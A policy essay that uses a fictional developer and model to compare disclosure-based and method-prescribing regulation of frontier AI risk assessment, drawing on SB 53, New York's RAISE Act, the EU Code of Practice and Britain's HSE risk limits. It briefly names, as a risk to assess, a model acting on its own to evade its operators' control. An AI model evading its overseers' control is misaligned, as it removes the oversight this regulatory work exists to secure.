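# Regulating AI risk assessment: requiring companies to disclose their process or prescribing the method

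## Two ways to regulate how companies assess AI risk

Frontier developers, which the law defines mostly by computing power and revenue, are companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's control systems. Since 2023, several have published accounts of this work, and a few American states and the European Union have made some version of it compulsory.

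A government can regulate how companies assess AI risk in two broad ways. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish whether and how it assesses and mitigates risks, but leaves the method to the company. A method rule prescribes how the company must carry out the assessment, such as which tests to run and how to interpret them. A company can satisfy a disclosure rule by clearly describing a poor assessment. Under a method rule, the regulator may prescribe a bad method, because the science is young. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called current techniques for evaluating AI models nascent and ad hoc. A disagreement about how much risk the public should tolerate underlies the choice between the two rules.

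### The four steps of risk management

Imagine a frontier developer called Larkfield, which has just finished training a model called Heron. Before releasing it, Larkfield's staff work through four steps.

They first identify risks by listing the ways Heron could contribute to severe harm. For example, a biology graduate might use it to grow a known pathogen, a criminal gang might use it to attack a water utility, or Heron might act on its own to evade its operators' controls. They won't later test for dangers they leave off this list.

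Next they analyse each risk by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For the pathogen, Larkfield gives one group of biology graduates access to Heron and another group only a search engine, then compares how well they do on the same laboratory planning task. The difference helps to estimate Heron's marginal risk, the risk that it adds compared with a baseline, which Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on. But the result depends on how skilled the volunteers are, how long they have, and whether the staff switch off Heron's safeguards for the test, all of which Larkfield chooses. Someone also has to judge what a difference in test scores implies about the chance of an attack.

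The third step is to compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion, the stated line between tolerable and intolerable risk. Larkfield might decide that Heron must not make a mass-casualty attack appreciably more likely. Since it cannot observe that likelihood directly, it will probably use a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which its own policy requires further safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025. Where to draw the line is a judgement about values, so better testing cannot settle it, though it can improve the estimate of the risk.

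Finally, Larkfield mitigates the risk. It can train Heron to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use it, or secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. Its staff then repeat the analysis to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, and compare it with the criterion. If no safeguard brings the risk below the criterion, Larkfield keeps Heron off the market.

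Companies record this in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a company publishes how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. In a system card, released with a particular model, it reports the model's tests, test results and safeguards.

### Six kinds of duty

Legislators can regulate this process more or less closely, using different kinds of legal duty. The table gives a sample clause for each kind and one way Larkfield could break it. In these clauses, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass casualties or very large damage, roughly as in California's SB 53 of 2025.

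| Duty | Sample clause | How Larkfield could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it considered the risks | "A developer shall state publicly whether it assessed the model for catastrophic risk before release." | It stays silent, or claims an assessment that never took place. |
| Describe how | "A developer shall publish the tests, thresholds and safeguards that it uses to assess and reduce catastrophic risk." | It leaves out a test, or misdescribes one. |
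| Follow the description | "A developer shall carry out the procedures that it has published." | It skips a promised test to meet a launch date. |
| Cover required content to a minimum quality | "The assessment shall cover biological, chemical and cyber misuse, in enough detail for a competent outsider to repeat each test." | It ignores cyber misuse, or reports results that nobody could reproduce. |
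| Have an outsider judge adequacy | "A developer shall not release a model until an independent verification organization has found its safeguards adequate." | It releases Heron without the finding. |
| Use a prescribed method | "A developer shall run the test in Schedule 1 with safeguards disabled, and shall treat a score above 60 as high risk." | It runs a different test, even a better one. |

Larkfield complies with the duty to say whether it does something even if the answer it publishes is "no", so the duty's force depends on how customers, journalists, investors and courts respond. California's legislators have proposed both this duty and a much heavier one on the same subject. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of a July draft of the later bill,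 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that developers disclose whether they had kept that ability.

Minimum content requirements can be general or detailed. Massachusetts regulations on toxic chemicals require firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents list eight topics that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspection. Detailed requirements are easier for an inspector to check but harder for a firm with an unusual plant to follow.

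Bills can also differ in what an outsider is supposed to judge. An independent verification organization, a licensed or certified body, judges whether Larkfield's safeguards are good enough. An auditor who checks only whether Larkfield did what its framework promised could pass the company even if it had promised little.

A pure disclosure rule requires companies only to say whether they assess risk and to describe how, while a pure method rule requires them to use a prescribed method. Legislators can add other duties to a disclosure rule without prescribing which test to run, and most real laws are mixtures of this sort. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

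### The outcome rule

An outcome rule requires that risk stay below a stated level, however the company achieves it. Such a rule might read: "A developer shall not release a model that raises the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack by more than the amount in Schedule 2." The legislature then decides how much risk is tolerable, whereas a disclosure rule leaves that decision to Larkfield. A method rule can also set a limit on risk, but less visibly. Whoever wrote "a score above 60" into the sample clause decided how much danger was too much, though the clause reads like a technical instruction.

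Outcome rules work well when officials can measure the outcome. In *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of how governments choose between regulatory instruments, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argued that such rules, which they call performance-based, generally cost less than prescribed technologies for the same result, because each firm finds its own cheapest means. The advantage shrinks when measurement is difficult or very expensive. They added that officials need not measure an output if they can project it accurately from something else, as they project carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel that a plant burns. For AI, the feared outcome is a rare catastrophe, and officials can't wait for it to happen before they enforce the rule. An outcome rule therefore depends on tests that predict harm, so a dispute over whether Larkfield has broken the rule soon turns into one over how it assesses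 risk.

### Requiring a process and publishing it

Coglianese and Lazer describe management-based regulation, a form of regulation that scholars had mostly overlooked. It requires firms to plan and run their own risk management towards a public goal, whether or not they publish it. Regulators who use it intervene when a firm plans, whereas other forms of regulation prescribe the technology a firm uses when it acts or limit the harm it produces. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for it is strongest where officials cannot measure the harm cheaply and cannot prescribe one technology because firms differ too much or change too fast. Both conditions hold for frontier AI.

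Food safety regulation is an example of this approach. Since 1996, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant lists and assesses the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and corrects any breach. These are Larkfield's four steps, applied to meat and poultry production instead of an AI model. The plant chooses its own limits and procedures, and federal inspectors may review its plan and records.

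Under this scheme, a method rule for AI is a very detailed kind of management-based regulation, since it governs how the company assesses risk and need not dictate the safeguard. Coglianese and Lazer warned that highly specific criteria take away the flexibility that justified this approach, although inspectors cannot consistently enforce vague ones. Disclosure rules are harder to classify because their place in the scheme depends on what legislators want them to achieve. If legislators want to inform the public, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in its own right. If legislators want managers to pay attention to the harm their firm causes, disclosure counts as an elementary form of management-based regulation that stops well short of requiring plans and procedures.

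Having a process and publishing it are therefore separate duties, and a legislature can impose either alone. Massachusetts imposed only the first in its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse that use, write a plan to reduce it, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. They don't have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it because the state treats it as proprietary. A law could instead require Larkfield to publish whatever it does about catastrophic risk, without requiring it to do anything about that risk.

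Coglianese and Lazer also modelled whether regulators should make firms follow their own plans. In their model, a firm learns its payoff from carrying out a plan only after it has done the planning. Without regulation, it plans if the expected payoff exceeds the cost of planning, and carries out the plan if the payoff proves positive. If planning looks unprofitable beforehand but carrying out the plan would be profitable, regulators need only require planning. If neither is profitable, which Coglianese and Lazer thought the most likely case, regulators must enforce both planning and implementation. Larkfield is probably in this last group, because it bears the whole cost of a delayed launch but only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

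Enforcing only the second stage can discourage firms from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it before costs. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan. Requiring Larkfield only to follow its own safety framework gives it the same incentive to investigate less and promise less. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a duty to implement plans also needs some requirement on the planning itself.

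### How the question reached AI law

Companies made the first general promises voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, follows the four steps closely. Signatories promise to assess risks, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot. They also promise to publish a safety framework, except for material that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

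The companies agreed to describe how they assess risk and to follow the process they described. They also agreed to keep risk below a limit that each company would set for itself, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, METR had counted twenty signatories and twelve published policies.

California's legislature meanwhile tried to put far more into law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, implement it as written and publish a redacted version. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and hire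 an outside auditor every year. The bill also contained a qualitative outcome rule, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Each developer would have chosen its own testing procedure, subject to a duty of reasonable care, so SB 1047, though demanding, is a poor example of a method rule.

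Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. His objections concerned the bill's scope and evidence, and he did not argue that the state should prefer disclosure to prescribed methods. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

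The working group he then convened led the turn towards disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues published its final report in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Their principle was "trust but verify". Policy should draw on what developers know about their own models, since they know them best, and somebody independent should then check their claims. As evidence of how little the public could see, they cited an index in which fourteen developers scored an average of 47 per cent for transparency about risks and 31 per cent for mitigations.

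The second half of the principle rests mainly on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they campaigned to cast doubt on the same finding when outsiders published it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency is necessary but insufficient without independent verification. They added that AI companies may not share the tobacco industry's motives. The analogy shows only that such concealment is possible. Some of their other examples favour more prescriptive rules. They praised California's building codes, which prescribe stair height and rail spacing, and noted that builders still put up houses every day. But regulators took long trial and error to balance those codes, and that method is poorly suited to catastrophic risks because each error could be a catastrophe.

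Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The Assembly committee said the July draft prescribed no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Legislators added a duty to hire outside auditors in July and removed it before the final vote. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, describes a common pattern in which the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. That record is better evidence of what industry would accept than of what reduces risk. New York's legislators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bill, but those in Illinois kept it.

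## Setting the level of risk that is tolerable

Both kinds of rule depend on a judgement about how much risk is too much, and people who argue over it often disagree about different things. They may dispute which harms count, how likely those harms are, how much risk the benefits justify, or who may decide for the people exposed. Better testing can narrow the disagreement about likelihood but does little to resolve the others, so regulators should find out what the parties dispute before asking for more evidence.

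### Four disagreements

Legislators have defined serious harm differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislators first chose 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They then adopted California's definition when they amended the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the European Commission also counts risks to fundamental rights, which need not involve any deaths.

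SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would arise from a single incident. If Heron gave dangerous medical advice to sixty people in sixty homes and all of them died, this would not qualify, however easy it was to foresee. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argued that accidents of this kind probably increase with the number of users. Testing cannot show whether sixty scattered deaths matter as much as sixty deaths in one attack.

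The disagreement about likelihood made the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as intended, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This was his personal estimate of the risk from future AI development. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cited the BBC.

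Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for work on the same technology, is far less worried. The JLW Newsletter (2026) gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as less than 0.01 per cent, without a date or time period. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Both are personal judgements, and neither came with a calculation that a regulator could check.

People can also agree about the danger but disagree about whether to accept it. Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger stayed, saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone in Hubinger's position might accept the estimate of 10 per cent and still think that the benefits of AI justify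 the risk, or that safety researchers reduce it by staying.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) splits the question of acceptable risk into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Weighing harms against benefits is especially difficult for AI because both often come from the same ability. For example, a model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins. Some companies already make this judgment themselves. Williams and colleagues noted that, under Meta's 2025 framework, the company considers potential benefits when deciding how to release a model below its "critical" threshold.

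The remaining disagreement is about who should set the limit. The victims of an attack planned with Heron's help would include people who had never used Heron, owned shares in Larkfield or voted in California. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on such risks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted in 2025 that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". As the rules below show, legislators have mostly left the choice to companies. A regulator might not set a stricter limit than a company would, but voters could hold someone responsible for it.

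### How Britain's safety regulator draws the line

Regulators in older industries often put numbers on tolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has explained at length how it reasons about such numbers.

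HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. It regards a risk in the bottom region as broadly acceptable and usually requires no further action. A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the operator assesses it properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

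For an individual's risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Person exposed | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The stricter limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", which also describes most of the people a frontier model might endanger.

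Under ALARP, an operator must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. That averages 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.1 over twenty years. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so removing the risk entirely for that period would be worth about £100,000. A safeguard that did this for £150,000 would cost more than the benefit, but not grossly more, so the operator would probably have to install it. The operator could reasonably refuse to install one that cost £5 million.

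HSE has never fixed the exact ratio. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions ten as a suggested maximum and says operators should pay more for safety as a risk approaches the intolerable limit. An AI company would find the calculation harder. A plant engineer can often estimate how much a second valve reduces the chance of a leak, but Larkfield has little data on how much a filter on Heron's answers reduces the chance of an attack.

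HSE combined three simpler principles in this framework because it found each inadequate alone. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which leads to a fixed limit on risk, but HSE objected that such limits lead assessors to rely on unrealistic worst cases. The second weighs the cost of each safeguard against its benefit, but sets no upper limit on risk. The third requires the best available technology whatever the circumstances, which HSE said would force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as a medicine manufacturer's. The combined framework sets a fixed upper limit on risk, weighs costs against benefits below that limit, and requires good practice as a minimum throughout.

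Even so, the numbers are rarely decisive. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, a rate far below the limit. Public concern often matters more. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, yet HSE enforced the rules firmly because landlords were endangering tenants to avoid the cost of simple checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk was low. HSE had good accident statistics in both cases, but what the public would tolerate did not depend on them alone.

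### A worked example: 50 deaths in one accident

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that the risk from a major industrial site should count as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a political judgement about industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Investigators assessed the danger, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

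The criterion is a guideline, and HSE warned that it might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry uses HSE's document widely and often badly. The criterion concerns disasters of about the size that SB 53 covers, but for AI it can serve only as an illustration.

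Suppose two teams estimate the yearly chance that Heron will contribute to an attack killing at least 50 people. One estimates 1 in 2,000, which is two and a half times the limit, so the risk is intolerable. The other estimates 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the limit, so the risk is tolerable if Larkfield keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Even if both teams ran the same tests on Heron and got the same results, their estimates could differ this much just because the first team assumed that ten times as many groups would attempt an attack.

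A more candid team might give a range, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000. The top of the range is ten times the limit and the bottom is a tenth of it, so the estimate doesn't show whether Heron meets the limit. The legislature could resolve this by stating which part of the range counts. If it chose the pessimistic end, Heron would fail, but Larkfield would have a reason to report narrower ranges than its evidence supported. HSE leans towards safety when uncertainty is high, and asks for stricter precautions if the harm would be irreversible. If a legislature sets a numerical limit without saying how to treat uncertainty, it leaves the hardest cases undecided.

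Whoever sets the limit also has to say what it applies to. HSE's criterion covers a single site. If ten developers each ran a separate risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 500. Applying the same limit to each model would allow an even higher combined risk, because each developer may offer several models.

In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE extends the criterion to larger accidents by assuming that an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer to be tolerable. The highest tolerable yearly frequency of an accident killing *N* or more people is therefore (1/5,000) × (50/*N*), or 0.01/*N*.

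| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year |

Every row after the first assumes proportionality. A regulator especially worried about very large disasters might require an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. An event killing 5,000 people would then be tolerable only if its chance were no more than 1 in 50 million a year. HSE noted that recent research had questioned adding a penalty of this kind. It also acknowledged that Britain had adopted no other criterion for the risk of multiple deaths, and that its policy was not to enforce reductions on that ground alone. The whole table is therefore extrapolated from a single political decision about a stretch of the Thames.

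For human extinction, the formula gives about 1 in 800 billion a year, which nobody could test. The limits for individuals are simpler to compare with, because extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly probability that it happens. Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, or a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. LeCun's 0.01 per cent would reach that limit only if all of it fell in a single year. Hubinger and LeCun could therefore accept the same limit and still disagree about whether AI development exceeds it. Neither estimate would settle whether a regulator should allow Heron, since both concern AI in general.

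### What AI rules leave open

HSE's criterion for accidents specifies both a severity, 50 deaths, and a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 specifies only a severity. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't give the probability at which a risk becomes material, so Larkfield could dismiss a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year as immaterial while a more cautious rival treated 1 in 20,000 as material. Large developers must publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

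New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, went further by barring large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called the duties to implement safeguards and withhold unsafe models "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks, in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The legislature later removed the ban, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms, and the amended act largely follows SB 53.

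The ban was an outcome rule with no numerical limit on risk. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, the act defined "critical harm" but left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. Larkfield could not have known before launch whether a court would consider 1 in 20,000 unreasonable. But the ban would have let someone outside the company decide that it tolerated too much risk. Under the amended act, the attorney general can penalise Larkfield for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about risk, and can do so without judging whether the framework tolerates too much risk.

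The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to set and justify an acceptance criterion for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. For most of the gravest risks, they define the criterion using measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

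Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities, safeguards that users might defeat, and improvements in the model after the assessment. This addresses the wide range in the worked example, though the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". They must also explain why their tiers keep risk acceptable, but they have no outside definition of "acceptable" to measure against. Larkfield could therefore comply with a lenient criterion if it argued well for it. But unlike a company that publishes a redacted framework in California, it would have to give the EU's AI Office the full text, so officials would see the argument.

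### Capability thresholds as substitutes for risk limits

Most companies set capability thresholds instead of stating a tolerable probability of harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving these thresholds from limits on risk. A company would first decide how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. It would then map the ways a model could lead to that harm, to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold. Staff would rely mainly on this threshold when deciding about releases, because they can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

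Suppose Larkfield applies HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year to Heron, and its analysts expect one serious attempt at a biological attack every ten years. Heron may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, since a tenth of 0.2 per cent is 1 in 5,000. Staff would look for the level of biological skill at which Heron's help would raise the chance of success by more than that, and set the threshold there. If the analysts instead expected one attempt every year, the permitted increase would drop to 0.02 percentage points and the threshold would have to be lower, even though Heron had not changed.

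A capability threshold set without this calculation does not account for how many people would misuse the model or how well society could defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and neglected how likely that was. They noted that this can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles, such as attackers having no access to the model, may prevent the harm. Setting thresholds without a risk limit can also make them inconsistent, so that a company unintentionally tolerates far more danger from cyberattacks than from pathogens. A risk limit measures both dangers in the same units. Because the company sets the limit in advance, managers also find it harder to see the results and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

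The main argument against relying on risk limits is that risk estimates are poor. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, which outsiders would struggle to challenge. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and play a larger part if estimates become more reliable.

Companies have largely kept the capability thresholds but skipped the risk limits meant to support them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance criteria in frontier AI are still mostly capability thresholds. In October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) described the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way.

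Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they rest on the assumption that a company should state its tolerance as a probability and a severity. But a company that won't state a number could still give a measurable condition in words, and the study found few such conditions.

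The vagueness matters most after a model crosses a capability threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies then judge whether their safeguards have reduced the risk enough to proceed. In making this judgment, they accept or reject the residual risk. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. An exact capability threshold can therefore make a framework look more precise than it is, because the decision to release a model that crosses it still depends on a word like "sufficiently".

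### Marginal risk and the accumulation of small increases

Companies also state tolerable risk in relative terms, as the amount of danger a model adds. Williams and colleagues consider this generally sensible. Catastrophes are too rare to measure total risk well, and a comparison is easier. The amount of added danger depends on the baseline. Larkfield could compare Heron with a world without AI, the models available in 2023, its own previous model, or whatever its competitors sell today.

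By October 2025, at least six companies had frameworks that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, with a promise to press for government regulation.

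These clauses assume that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, extra safeguards on Heron cost Larkfield money and protect almost nobody. This holds only if the rival's model is as capable and its safeguards are weaker, and Larkfield may be unable to establish either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed a threshold. The argument also requires that the danger not grow with the number of users and that attackers gain nothing by combining two models. Williams and colleagues doubted that these conditions would usually hold. They added that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

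Their other objection is that small increases add up. Suppose developers release ten models in turn, and each adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people. Each developer compares its model with those already on sale, finds the increase small and goes ahead. If the increases add together, the fourth release brings the total to HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, and the tenth brings it to 1 in 2,000, although no developer has broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges it as a problem. Williams and colleagues pointed out that standards can also fall suddenly if one careless release leads several companies to relax their safeguards at once.

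The objection applies to a baseline that moves with the market, but not to a fixed one. Anthropic's framework used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing a model before safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum replied that a permanently fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker protections, and that it would not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A regulator could instead limit the total risk and let each company measure how much it adds. Someone would then have to add up the risk across the industry, which Larkfield cannot do because it knows only its own models well.

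California's SB 53 sets part of the baseline for measuring risk, but no limit on how much risk is tolerable. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Larkfield may therefore discount what Heron's users could learn from a library, but not what they could learn only from a rival's model. The exclusion determines which risks Larkfield's framework must cover, but the company could still write a clause that lowers its safeguards when a competitor lowers theirs.

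## Writing a rule that requires disclosure

California's SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is tolerable, but it specifies what the company must write down, publish and report to the state. New York's legislators copied most of its wording. Other legislatures that want a disclosure rule for frontier AI will probably start from the same text. Small differences in the wording determine how much the public learns.

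### Who must disclose, and about which risks

California divides developers into two groups. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can pass that threshold by training an existing model further. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers need only publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

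In 2025 legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. Under the higher threshold, a start-up that had spent billions of investors' money on training but had little revenue would not have to publish a safety framework. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

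SB 53 also limits the kinds of danger that count. A danger must meet the minimum for casualties or damage, and it must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a gang directed Heron step by step through an attack on a water utility, the human supervision would probably put the attack outside the definition, however many people it killed. Larkfield could then leave that danger out of its framework and still comply.

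### The safety framework and the duty to follow it

Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. Several are steps in risk management: setting and assessing capability thresholds, applying safeguards, and reviewing whether those safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Others cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to incidents, follows national and international standards, and makes sure that staff carry out the framework. The developer must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, when it will update the framework, and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models.

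SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its process in a framework, and also to "implement" and "comply with" that framework. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to test every new model with the safeguards switched off, but its staff skip the test to meet a launch date. Openly admitting this would satisfy a rule that required only disclosure, but under SB 53 Larkfield has still broken the law.

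But Larkfield can change the promise it wrote. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The clause doesn't delay the change until publication, so Larkfield could argue that it dropped the test the day before the launch and was free to tell the public a month later. A drafter could prevent this by making changes take effect only on publication. Larkfield would still have the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer identified, to promise little in the first place.

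### The transparency report

The framework is a plan that covers all of a company's frontier models. SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a separate transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day it releases the model. A system card can serve as this report.

Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use, if any. A customer might find most of this on a product page. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

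Two invented disclosures for Heron show how much room the word "summaries" leaves. The first is thin:

> We assessed Heron for catastrophic risk under our Frontier AI Framework. The assessments covered biological, chemical and cyber misuse and loss of control. Heron did not reach any threshold that requires further safeguards. Outside experts took part in some of the testing. We completed all other steps that the framework requires.

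The second covers only the biological assessment:

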